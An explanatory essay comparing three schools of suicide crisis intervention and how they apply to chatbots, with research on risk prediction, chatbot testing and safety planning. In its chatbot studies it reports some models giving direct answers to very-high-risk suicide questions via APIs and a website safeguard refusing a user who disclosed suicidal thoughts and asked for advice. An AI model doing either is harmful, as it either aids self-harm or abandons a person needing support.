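# Which School of Suicide Crisis Intervention a Conversational AI Should Follow

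## What a suicidal crisis is, and the three schools of response

Anyone who is thinking about suicide, or who is worried about someone else, can find a helpline for their country at findahelpline.com.

A suicidal crisis is a period in which a person has thoughts of suicide and more distress than they can cope with. People in crisis have long turned to relatives, doctors, clergy and telephone helplines, and many now turn to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A chatbot can keep talking, give a helpline number or refuse to continue. Each of these replies reflects a theory of what helps a suicidal person, even if the developer never stated it. Clinicians and crisis workers were debating such theories long before chatbots existed, and their positions fall roughly into three schools: collaborative safety planning, risk-averse referral and escalation, and autonomy with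 non-coercion.

### Thoughts, intent, plans and attempts

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide of any strength. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead or not to wake up, but doesn't think of acting on the wish. It is active when the person thinks of killing themselves. Intent means some readiness to act on the thoughts. A plan is a worked-out idea of how and when. An attempt is an act of self-injury with at least some wish to die, however slight the injury.

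Clinicians often use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale to rank suicidal thoughts by severity. Level 1 is a passive wish to be dead, and level 2 is nonspecific active thoughts of suicide. At level 3 the person has thought about how, without intending to act. Level 4 adds some intent, and level 5 adds a specific plan. Researchers also use these levels to test chatbots. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) wrote opening messages for a simulated user at level 1, at level 2 and at levels 4 and 5, to see whether a chatbot responds differently to a wish to sleep forever than to a stated intention to die today.

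Non-suicidal self-injury is separate from this ladder. It means deliberately hurting oneself without any intent to die, often to relieve emotional pain, so it is not a weak form of suicide attempt. Yet the two often occur in the same people, and a history of self-injury is among the better indicators of later suicide risk, so a helper still has to take it seriously. When someone sends a chatbot a short message about wanting to hurt themselves, they may or may not intend to die, and the chatbot can only find out by asking a further question.

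People move up and down the ladder rather than climbing it one rung at a time. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop that the nonprofit Partnership on AI held with AI companies, clinicians and people who had lived through suicidal crises, notes that a person can move toward crisis and back toward stability within a single conversation. Researchers track this movement with short surveys sent to a person's phone several times a day. In *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking*, for instance, participants rated from 0 to 9 at each prompt how intensely they wanted to kill themselves right then, how strongly they intended to do it, and how strongly they could resist the urge. The ratings can diverge, as when someone wants very much to die but feels quite able to resist.

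Estimates of how long a severe suicidal state lasts depend on how often people are surveyed. In *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023) estimated that a state of severe suicidal desire lasts 9.5 hours using surveys at the usual spacing, but 1.4 hours using much more frequent surveys. High intent was briefer on average than high desire. Thoughts of self-injury fluctuate similarly. In *The Short-Term Course of Nonsuicidal Self-Injury Among Individuals Seeking Psychiatric Treatment*, patients' ratings taken less than two hours apart differed by at least a standard deviation about 23% of the time, and their confidence that they could resist shifted as often as the urge did.

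If the shorter estimate is about right, a helper who keeps someone company for an evening may see them past the worst of that episode, which is one reason to think a conversation could help. The estimate comes from a statistical model, though, and a severe spell can return within hours of ending. Because severity can change this quickly, a chatbot that rates a user "low risk" at the third message and never asks again may be badly wrong by the thirtieth. Even a fresh assessment predicts attempts poorly.

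### Three schools

**Collaborative safety planning** prepares a person for the next crisis, since crises pass and come back. Helper and person together write a safety plan, a short list of the person's own warning signs, things that have helped before, people to contact and ways to make the surroundings safer. The last of these, called means safety, involves putting time or distance between a person in crisis and anything they could use to harm themselves. The person supplies the content, because only they know what their crises feel like, and the helper supplies the structure and asks about gaps. The plan succeeds if the person uses it when the thoughts return and does not make an attempt. A phone number alone is not enough, and Saltz and Leibowicz say that telling someone to call 988, the US crisis line, is not a safety plan.

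**Risk-averse referral and escalation** aims to get anyone in danger to somebody with the training and authority to act. Its proponents worry that an unqualified helper will be the last one a person talks to. The helper judges the level of risk and decides the response accordingly, usually by following a protocol. If the risk is low, the helper makes a referral. If the helper judges that the person is at imminent risk, meaning likely to attempt suicide within hours or days unless something changes, the response is active rescue, which means sending emergency services with or without the person's consent. The physician Ateev Mehrotra described the high-risk end of this range in Coast Reporter's *Study says AI chatbots inconsistent in handling suicide-related queries*: a doctor who believes a patient is at high risk has a responsibility to intervene and can "put a hold on their civil liberties",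 a power that society has decided to allow. The intervention succeeds if the person reaches qualified help and survives.

"Risk-averse" can refer to the risk that the person dies or the risk that the helper is blamed, and the distinction matters a good deal for companies. A developer can reduce its own exposure to blame with a hard stop, a reply that ends or refuses the conversation and shows only crisis resources, whether or not the user ever calls. Clinicians in this tradition would hardly recognise that as their method, because nobody makes sure that help arrives.

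**Autonomy with non-coercion** leaves the decision to the person in crisis. The helper may offer outside help as often as seems kind, but involves no one else without consent. The aim is to let people speak plainly about wanting to die without losing control over what happens next. Success means that the person told the truth, stayed in the conversation for as long as it was useful and would come back. Survival counts too, and people in this school argue that coercion leads to deaths by teaching people to keep quiet. According to the website Speaking of Suicide (2025), many people fear that whoever they tell will call the emergency number, and that police will then take them to a psychiatric hospital against their will. People with experience of suicidal crisis told Saltz and Leibowicz that some avoid helplines for this reason, and that a police visit is more dangerous for members of minorities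 who face more police violence.

The hardest fact for this third school is that some people keep their intentions secret because they do not want anyone to stop them, as the same passage of Speaking of Suicide acknowledges. A promise never to intervene protects their secrecy too. Whether the promise saves more people than it loses is hard to study, because people who stayed silent seldom appear in the data.

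In practice, services mix all three schools. A clinician may write a safety plan with a patient on Monday and use legal powers to detain the same patient on Thursday. Some helplines listen at length and leave the caller in charge until the worker judges the danger imminent, then call the police. Many services also draw on Question, Persuade, Refer, which trains laypeople to ask about suicide directly, persuade the person to accept help and connect them to it. This method ends in a referral, but the earlier steps depend on winning the person's agreement. Services differ mainly in what they try first and what makes them move to another approach.

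Developers also have no professional consensus to copy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how psychiatrists and psychologists rated the chatbot's replies in serious mental health conversations as desirable or undesirable. Pairs of raters agreed 71 to 77% of the time. If the two ratings had been equally common, they would have agreed half the time by chance.

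### What a chatbot can do

Seven actions are open to a chatbot, or to the company that runs it.

A conversational AI can keep talking with the user. It can ask directly whether the user is thinking of suicide and whether they have a plan. It can refuse part of a request while still engaging with the rest, for example by declining to help with a goodbye note but talking about what led the user to want one. It can show a helpline number, which is a cold referral if the user has to use it alone. It can help write a safety plan. It can also escalate outside the conversation by alerting a person, such as a relative or a reviewer at the company, or by alerting the emergency services.

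Followed strictly, the schools would use these actions as follows.

| Action | Safety planning | Referral and escalation | Autonomy and non-coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | Yes; a plan takes time to write | Until someone qualified takes over | Yes; this is most of the help |
| Ask directly | Yes, to learn what the plan must cover | Yes, to set the level of response | Yes, if the answer triggers nothing the user has not agreed to |
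| Refuse part of a request | Anything that would make an attempt easier | The same, and perhaps the whole conversation | Anything that would make an attempt easier, with the reason given |
| Show a helpline | As one entry in the plan | At once, and again after a refusal | As an offer the user may decline |
| Help write a safety plan | The central task | Better left to a professional | If the user wants one |
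| Alert a person | Someone the user has named in the plan | When risk looks high | Only with consent |
| Alert emergency services | When the plan has failed and danger is imminent | At imminent risk, with or without consent | Only with consent |

The columns look similar until the user refuses outside help. Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots in this situation, using a simulated user who disclosed suicidal thoughts and then turned down each suggestion of outside help. All 17 recommended such help at first. After the refusals, their responses varied, with some dropping the subject at once and others repeating the referral ten times.

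Much of what a human helper does has no equivalent on the list. A friend can visit, sit in the waiting room, or take something dangerous out of the house and keep it. A nurse can make a warm handoff, staying with the person until another helper has taken over. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety, but leave open whether a chatbot could make one. A counsellor can follow up in person. A chatbot could send a message the next morning if its developer had built that in, but nobody would go to the person's home if they didn't reply.

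Clinicians also have information that a chatbot usually lacks. Past attempts are the strongest predictor of later ones, but most AI systems have access only to the medical history that a user chooses to type. The law also holds clinicians to a duty of care. Mehrotra complained that chatbots have no such responsibility and mostly give the person a phone number and leave them to deal with the problem. The emergency row of the table is largely theoretical, because as of early 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that reported users to the police over self-harm.

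### How many people this concerns

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI, which estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) calculated that this is about 1.2 million people every week, based on 800 million weekly users. OpenAI does not appear to have published an update, and researchers were still citing the 0.15% in November 2026.

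The 0.15% estimate is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Such conversations are rare, so a detector that catches a useful share of them will also flag many harmless ones, and OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved. If a third of the flagged users were false alarms, 800,000 people would remain. The estimate could just as easily be too low, because it counts only explicit signs of planning or intent. Someone who types only that they wish they would not wake up is not counted. OpenAI's separate count of messages, which includes implicit signs and ideation without intent, comes to 0.05% of all messages.

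The broader figures depend even more on definitions. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, ran a classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. Only 0.21% qualified when the definition required a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, but 4.90% did when any mention of mental health was enough, a 23-fold difference. Counts of people vary as widely. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, found reports running from 3% to 70% of AI users and estimated the figure at about 27%. Among young people in the United States, 19.2% of respondents to the survey in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody,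 so many teenagers have no adult who could notice what the chatbot replied.

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, questioned 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for comfort or advice. Most were already receiving clinical care. The most common reason participants gave for turning to a chatbot was that they did not want to burden other people. This is worrying because, according to one leading theory of suicide, the belief that one is a burden is a cause of the wish to die. It also means that advice to "talk to someone you trust" tells many users to do what they were trying to avoid.

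In the same survey, the more severe a participant's condition, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate in a crisis. Someone in the autonomy school would take this as a warning that escalation will drive away the people in most danger. Clinicians in the referral school already know this pattern as help negation, in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. They see overcoming that reluctance as part of the helper's job.

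## How well suicide risk can be judged

A helper who means to overcome someone's reluctance first has to judge how much danger that person is in. Clinicians start by asking whether the person has thought about suicide, how often, whether they have a plan, whether they mean to act on it and what has stopped them so far. Many use the Columbia scale to structure the conversation. The five levels of ideation are one of its four parts. The others record details of the most severe thoughts (such as how often they come and how long they last), suicidal behaviour, and the physical harm that any attempts caused.

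Clinicians then consider the answers alongside the person's history and circumstances. Besides past attempts, Saltz and Leibowicz list legal trouble, isolation, past trauma and access to means among the risk factors. Clinicians also listen for what a person may not say outright, such as a sense of being cut off from everyone. They look for protective factors too, such as close relationships, reasons for living and being in treatment. A person can be severely depressed and recently bereaved and still have ties that keep them safe, so clinicians can't judge how protected someone is by which risk factors are absent.

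### Asking about suicide

Many people worry that asking about suicide will put the idea into someone's head. According to *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?*, professionals often share this worry, and some avoid going into detail because they are unsure how to ask or respond. A developer with the same worry might train a chatbot to skip the question and go straight to a helpline number.

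Research gives little support to the fear that asking people about suicide makes them more suicidal. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed studies of adults and adolescents, both in the general population and in groups at higher risk. None of the studies found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among the people asked. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2017) pooled 13 articles and also found no significant harm. Randomised trials test the question most directly, because chance decides who is asked. In one trial, *Impact of screening for risk of suicide*, screening did not appear to make London family doctors' patients with signs of depression more likely to feel that life was not worth living.

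*The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* reports that, across 18 studies, exposure to questions or other material about suicide was associated with a small drop in suicidal thoughts, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and with lower odds of suicidal behaviour. The drop in thoughts was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. This benefit is less certain than the absence of harm, because some of the evidence compares people before and after exposure, and people who join a study in a bad state tend to improve somewhat whatever the researchers ask.

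A chatbot could also ask far more often than a doctor does. The closest evidence comes from phone surveys. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, 83 young outpatients in China answered questions about suicidal thoughts three times a day, typically for two weeks. Their thoughts became less severe on average, though not in everyone, and the study had no unsurveyed group for comparison. *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* reports that some of its participants, who were at particularly high risk, said the surveys intensified or even triggered their suicidal thoughts. The effect faded within hours and nobody reported that it influenced their plans or behaviour, but participants had also been told to stop if the surveys became too much.

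So a chatbot has good reason to ask plainly about suicide, and to ask again when something in the conversation changes. It has much less reason to repeat the whole Columbia scale every few messages to someone who has said they don't want to answer. The evidence comes mostly from patients and volunteers who agreed to take part in research, not from people who opened a chatbot for some other purpose.

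### What the answers can predict

Asking people about suicidal thoughts is safe, but their answers are a poor guide to who will die by suicide. AusDoc's *Landmark study shakes long-held view on risks of suicide ideation* reports Australian research in which almost none of the patients who told a doctor about suicidal thoughts later died by suicide, while most people who did die by suicide had denied having them. Both findings can be true because suicidal thoughts are common and suicide is rare.

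Some of those denials were probably honest when the patient gave them, since suicidal thoughts can return within hours. Other patients hide their intentions or, being ambivalent, disclose only some of what they are thinking. The wording of the question can matter too. A clinician who asks "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" makes it easier for the patient to say no. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* (McCabe, Bergen and colleagues, 2023) notes that clinicians rated most people as being at no or low risk at their last contact before death. The researchers therefore filmed 46 emergency department assessments to study how clinicians asked the question and how patients responded.

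Adding more information helps less than one might expect. In 2017 Joseph Franklin and colleagues pooled 50 years of studies of risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and found that prediction was only slightly better than chance. Melia, Francis and colleagues point out in *Using a Safety Planning Mobile App to Address Suicidality in Young People* (2023) that prediction had not improved over that period. Franklin's team hoped machine learning would do better, because it can combine hundreds of weak signals.

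Statistical models help to some extent in judging suicide risk. *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*, an article in Becker's Behavioral Health, describes an analysis of 89,957 patients at 12 Boston-area hospitals. The researchers compared clinicians' risk ratings with emergency visits for suicide attempts over the following 90 and 180 days, and found that statistical models improved the predictions. But when Bradley Belsher and colleagues reviewed models of this kind in 2019, they found that usually no more than 1 in 100 of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so. Better models do not easily remove this problem. Most of the models classified the great majority of people correctly, but a model can achieve high overall accuracy mainly by being right about the many people who do not die by suicide.

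The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people for whom the prediction comes true. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, estimated from practice that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years (quoted in Saltz and Leibowicz).

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment. Clinicians should instead find out what the person needs and how to keep them safe. Melia and colleagues likewise see such guidance as a reason to put effort into a thorough assessment and a safety plan. Clinicians can still use the Columbia questions in that conversation, because knowing that someone has a specific plan helps them decide what to discuss next.

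Some in the field would keep risk levels, because services have to decide whom to see first and the referral school needs some threshold for acting without consent. Critics reply that a service may send someone home shortly before an attempt because they were rated "low", or detain someone after the crisis has passed because they were rated "high".

### Prediction at the scale of a chatbot

A hypothetical example shows what these limits mean for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Each week, 1.2 million people have ChatGPT conversations that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that 1 in 100 of them would attempt suicide within the period that matters, though nobody knows the real proportion. Suppose also that the company has a detector that flags 80% of the people who would make an attempt (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 90% of those who would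 not (its specificity). Both figures are generous for a task this hard.

The positive predictive value follows from three numbers:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The base rate is the proportion of people who would make an attempt. The table shows the result for base rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

| | 1 in 100 would attempt | 1 in 1,000 would attempt |
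|---|---|---|
| People who would attempt | 12,000 | 1,200 |
| Correctly flagged | 9,600 | 960 |
| Missed | 2,400 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 118,800 | 119,880 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.5% | 0.8% |

If 1 person in 100 would make an attempt, the detector flags about 12 people who would not for each one who would. At 1 in 1,000, it flags about 125. The number of false alarms hardly changes between the columns because nearly everyone in both would not make an attempt. For even half of the flags to be right, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.2% in the first case and 99.92% in the second.

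The flag does provide some information. In the first column, 1 in 13 flagged people would make an attempt, compared with 1 in 100 people overall. Whether that is enough depends on what the company does next.

Suppose the company shows a helpline number to everyone the detector flags. The 118,800 people who didn't need one see a few extra lines of text, which some of them may find irritating or impersonal. That is a minor drawback when 9,600 people might use the number. It is so minor that the company hardly needs the detector, and could show the number to all 1.2 million people, including the 2,400 whom the detector misses.

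Now suppose it sends the police. The same error means 118,800 unneeded visits. Some will end in a forced trip to hospital or in violence, and many of the people visited may never tell anyone about suicidal thoughts again. For the policy to do more good than harm, the average benefit to each person correctly flagged would have to be more than 12 times the average harm to each person wrongly flagged. Preventing a death might well be worth that much harm, but the average benefit is much smaller than one life per visit, because a police visit does not always prevent an attempt and many attempts are not fatal. At 1 in 1,000, the benefit would have to be 125 times the harm.

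Someone in the referral school could fairly object that nobody proposes sending police to everyone with a high score, only to people who say they are about to act or have already begun. If a third of the people who write such a message would make an attempt, the same detector would be right about 80% of the time. That proportion is invented, like the others, but a plain statement of immediate intent can still justify much stronger action than a pattern that a model has inferred from someone's mood. The objection doesn't help with people who give no such warning.

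### How chatbots' judgements compare with clinicians'

Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND led the best-known comparison. His team wrote 30 questions about suicide and asked clinicians to score each one for the risk that an answer could help someone act on suicidal thoughts (Euronews, 2025). The questions ranged from requests for national statistics to requests for dangerous detail. In October 2024, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide, new study finds*, the team asked each of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, every question 100 times.

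The models' answers matched the clinicians' risk ratings only at the extremes. None of the models directly answered any question that the clinicians had rated very high risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk ones. HealthDay's *Chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that the odds of a direct answer were statistically no different for low-, medium- or high-risk questions than for very-low-risk ones. Claude's odds of answering directly were about twice ChatGPT's, and Gemini's were about a tenth of ChatGPT's.

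However, these clinicians rated questions, not the people asking them. A student writing an essay and a person in danger can type the same question, and the study tested only whether a model holds back when the question itself is dangerous.

In March 2026, Cantor, Huang and colleagues put the same 30 questions to newer models from five companies (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). They tested each model twice, once on the company's consumer website and once through its application programming interface (API), which other businesses use to build products on the model. The table shows their statistical estimates of how often the models gave a direct answer.

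| Clinicians' rating of the question | Consumer website | API |
|---|---|---|
| Very low risk | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Low | 94.3% | 97.6% |
| Medium | 72.4% | 85.8% |
| High | 34.3% | 58.5% |
| Very high | 8.7% | 24.7% |

In the middle of the range, these models hold back more as the clinicians' risk rating rises, which the 2024 models did not clearly do. But the three 2024 models, also tested through APIs, refused every very-high-risk question, while in 2026 newer models from the same three companies answered about a fifth of those questions directly through the API. On the websites, extra safeguards caught most such answers. A small company that builds a homework helper or a game character on the API does not get those safeguards and would have to add its own.

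A refusal can also be the wrong response. In one of the 30 questions, a user reported suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. Claude's website gave direct advice all 100 times. Grok's website never did, although the same model gave it every time through the API. The safeguard added by xAI, the company behind Grok, seems to have reacted to the subject regardless of what the user needed.

Fewer studies have tested whether models can judge a person's risk, and most used older models. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, found that chatbots both overestimated and underestimated risk. It describes a study by Lauderdale, Schmitt and colleagues (2025), *Effectiveness of generative AI-large language models’ recognition of veteran suicide risk*, which compared ChatGPT and Gemini models with mental health professionals. The models rated the most acute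 cases too low and the least acute too high. GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran, which avoids missing an emergency but does not distinguish between levels of risk.

Risk is even harder to judge from real crisis conversations. *Large Language Models in Automated Suicide Risk Factor Monitoring* reports on an AI model that read 100 transcripts from a German youth crisis helpline. With the best prompting method listed, the model identified 44% of the cases that human raters considered high risk, and correctly left 81% of the rest unflagged. If it predicted future suicide attempts equally well, and 1 in 100 of the 1.2 million people would make one, it would correctly flag 5,280 people and wrongly flag 225,720, a positive predictive value of 2.3%.

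The models of 2024 were rather better at knowing how to talk to a suicidal person, which is a different skill from judging risk. In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) had three of them rate possible replies to people with suicidal thoughts, using a standard test for counsellors. All three rated the replies more leniently than experts did. According to *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, Claude's ratings were still closer to the experts' than those of trained mental health professionals, while ChatGPT did about as well as counsellors with master's degrees and Gemini about as well as untrained school staff.

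Current models are much stronger but have a similar weakness: they often miss unstated distress, as when a user simply asks for help with a farewell note, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Nearly all of these tests count a judgement as correct when it agrees with a clinician's, but clinicians' own ratings predict attempts poorly, so even a model that matched them perfectly would too. To learn whether a chatbot can do better, researchers would have to find out what happened to its users afterwards.

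### Carrying warning signs from one conversation to the next

Unlike a clinician who remembers a patient's crisis from last week, a chatbot may by default begin each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so a request that would be alarming in light of an earlier conversation can look ordinary. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this. A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of danger. When a serious concern comes up later, ChatGPT can draw on the notes to decide whether to calm the situation, withhold details or suggest something safer. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only in rare, high-risk situations.

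In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases, a round of updates improved ChatGPT's rate of safe responses on suicide and self-harm by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations, and by 50% within single long conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean going from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. It also doesn't say how often ChatGPT becomes cautious with someone who is in no danger, although it found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the summaries and without them.

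OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. A mistaken note can make ChatGPT treat a novelist as a person in crisis in conversations unrelated to the novel.

Users lose some privacy because they can't fully opt out. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains how to review, correct and delete what the chatbot remembers, but adds that turning memory off does not stop the limited use of earlier context for safety. The page lists no way to read or correct a safety note. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the chatbot may also use information from earlier conversations for safety in temporary chats, which many people presumably choose because they want a fresh start.

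Clinicians in the referral school would probably find this reasonable, since they consider it negligent to ignore a patient's history. Someone in the autonomy school would point out that patients usually know their doctor keeps a file, and in many countries can ask to see it. A ChatGPT user who gets an unexpectedly guarded reply has no obvious way to find out whether a message they wrote in distress last week is the reason.

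## Safety planning with a human helper

Nobody can reliably predict who will attempt suicide, so helpers need something useful to offer everyone who has suicidal thoughts. Emergency departments used to do little more than assess a patient's risk and, if they decided against admission, refer the patient to an outpatient clinic. In *Safety Planning Intervention*, Stanley and Brown (2012) cite research in which between 11% and 50% of people who had attempted suicide refused outpatient treatment or dropped out very quickly. They had developed a single session of 20 to 45 minutes, after which patients go home with a written plan for the next crisis.

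### The six steps

The helper first asks the patient to tell the story of the latest crisis, including what led up to it, how they reacted and what happened afterwards. Most of the plan comes from that story. The table gives the plan of a fictional patient, Daniel, a 34-year-old chef who went to an emergency department after a night of suicidal thoughts and is about to go home. The questions are shortened from Stanley, Brown and colleagues' *Safety Plan Treatment Manual to Reduce Suicide Risk* (2008), a guide for clinicians who treat US veterans.

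| Step | What the helper asks | What Daniel writes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning signs | How will you know when to use the plan? | Lying awake after a late shift, going over the divorce. Thinking "they'd manage fine without me". Not answering my brother's messages. |
| 2. Things I can do alone | What could take your mind off it, even briefly, without contacting anyone? | Walk the dog to the canal and back. Bake bread. |
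| 3. People and places that distract me | Who or what place takes your mind off your problems? You don't have to say how you feel. | The café by the station (opens at 6). Text Marek about the football. |
| 4. People I can ask for help | Whom could you tell that you are in a crisis? | My brother Tom. If he's at work, Aunt Ruth. |
| 5. Professionals | Which professionals would you be willing to contact? | Dr Shah's clinic until 5. After that, the crisis line or the hospital. |
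| 6. Safer surroundings | What should we put out of reach, who could help, and for how long? | Tom comes round tonight and takes away what we talked about. He keeps it until the end of June, then we talk again. |

When Daniel notices a warning sign, he starts at step 2 and moves on only if the step he has tried doesn't help. On some nights the walk will be enough. Stanley and Brown put the solitary activities first because someone who gets through a bad hour alone learns that they can resist the urge, and feels less vulnerable to it.

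The early steps also require less disclosure. At step 3 Daniel can text a friend about football without admitting that anything is wrong, and he tells someone about the crisis only at step 4. That should suit people who, like many in Varadarajan's survey, do not want to burden anyone. Steps 3 and 4 may need different people, since a friend who is good company may respond badly to hearing about suicide. The helper therefore asks whether each contact would calm things down or make them worse.

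At step 5, the helper asks what the patient expects to happen if they call. Stanley and Brown tell clinicians to openly discuss any fear of hospital or an unwanted rescue, and to list only professionals the patient is willing to contact. Supporters of the autonomy school could agree with most of this.

Means safety comes last in the conversation because a person who has just listed several other ways to cope is more likely to agree to put dangerous items out of reach. For anything very dangerous, the plan should name someone else to collect and store it, because handling it could put the person at greater risk. Even then, the person may turn to another method. Foster, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) caution in *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* that clinicians should not ask a young patient who reports no current suicidal thoughts to imagine what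 they would use.

Patients may skip a step that feels like a burden, and they don't have to follow the steps in order in an emergency. If Daniel can't keep himself safe even for a short time, he should go straight to the hospital.

Once the plan is written, the helper asks Daniel how likely he is to use it, what might stop him and where he will keep it. The two may rehearse finding and following it. Stanley and colleagues mention that some veterans disliked the name "safety plan", and they suggest "Plan B" instead. They also recommend reviewing the plan after each use, because a strategy that looked sensible in a clinic may not help during a crisis.

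### What the plan replaced

Clinicians used to rely on the no-suicide contract, in which the patient promises, aloud or in writing, not to attempt suicide and to contact a professional in a crisis. A contract doesn't necessarily tell the patient what to do when suicidal thoughts return. Stanley and Brown knew of no randomised trial of such contracts. Clinicians had observed that a signed promise could ease their own anxiety, but a patient who has promised may hide suicidal thoughts to avoid disappointing the clinician.

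In *Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk*, Bryan, Mintz and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 97 suicidal US soldiers to three groups. In the first, 32 soldiers signed a contract for safety. In the second, 32 made a crisis response plan, which is similar to a safety plan and usually fits on an index card. The 33 in the third group made the same plan and also discussed their reasons for living. Unlike Stanley and Brown's method, a crisis response plan leaves out means safety, according to *Suicide Safety Planning* (Moscardini, Hill and colleagues, 2020).

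Over six months, the soldiers with a plan made 75% fewer suicide attempts than those with a contract, according to the University of Utah's *Intervention reduces soldier suicide*. Those with a plan also spent fewer days in hospital, and their suicidal thoughts subsided faster. But only eight soldiers made an attempt, five of the 32 with a contract and three of the 65 with a plan, so a couple more or fewer attempts would have changed the 75% figure considerably.

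Adding reasons for living to the plan made no difference to those results, but it may have had an immediate effect. *Effect of crisis response planning on patient mood and clinician decision making* (Bryan, Mintz and colleagues, 2018), a second analysis of the same soldiers, found that both kinds of plan reduced negative feelings more than the contract did. Clinicians who did not know which intervention each soldier had received gave all three groups similar risk ratings, but the soldiers who had talked about reasons for living were less likely to be admitted to a psychiatric ward.

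### Evidence in adults

Barbara Stanley led the best-known study of the full method, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2018. It covered 1,640 patients who came to the emergency departments of nine US veterans' hospitals with suicidal concerns. Five hospitals offered a safety plan and follow-up phone calls, and four gave their usual care. Over the next six months, 3.03% of the patients who got the plan and calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.29% of the others, a difference of one person in every 44. The patients who got the plan and calls also had about twice the odds of attending at least one outpatient mental health appointment.

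Foster and colleagues mistakenly call this a randomised trial. Patients got a plan if they happened to go to a hospital that offered one, so some of the difference could come from the hospitals or the people they serve.

In 2021 Nuij and colleagues pooled six studies of safety planning and similar methods. People who received one of these interventions had 0.57 times the risk of suicidal behaviour of people who did not (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80). The evidence on suicidal thoughts is mixed. The pooled results gave no good evidence of an effect, but the soldiers in Bryan's study improved faster, and two narrative reviews, covering 20 and 22 studies, concluded that suicidal thoughts decline too.

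A safety plan could plausibly change behaviour more than thoughts. Daniel's plan is meant to get him through the night without an attempt, and it does nothing about the divorce or the late shifts. Researchers who measure only suicidal thoughts could therefore miss a plan's main benefit, or credit it with an improvement that would have come anyway as the crisis passed.

However, the 0.57 does not isolate the effect of the six steps. Nuij's team included a Taiwanese trial of crisis postcards combined with case management, and a Swiss trial of a brief therapy for people who had attempted suicide. Two of the largest studies in the pool, including Stanley's, were not randomised.

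The strongest recent evidence comes from US jails. In *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, Weinstock, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people awaiting trial who had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with some intent in the past month. They randomly assigned some participants to make a safety plan with a clinician in jail and receive calls from the same clinician after release. The comparison group also received some help, because the researchers monitored everyone for a year and referred people in emergencies.

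The team followed the 655 participants who went home. Those with a plan averaged 1.82 "suicide events" a year, which include attempts, preparations for an attempt, suicide-related hospital stays and deaths. The comparison group averaged 3.11. The plan group had 42% fewer events overall and 55% fewer attempts.

About the same share of people got through the year without any event whether they had a plan (45.3%) or not (46.6%). The difference in averages came from people who had repeated crises. In the comparison group, 27 people had ten or more events, compared with 12 in the plan group. Planning seems to have made repeated crises less frequent, but it did not make people more likely to avoid crises altogether. Weinstock and colleagues also list fewer weeks of active suicidal thoughts as a benefit, but that difference (10.4 weeks against 12.9) was not statistically significant.

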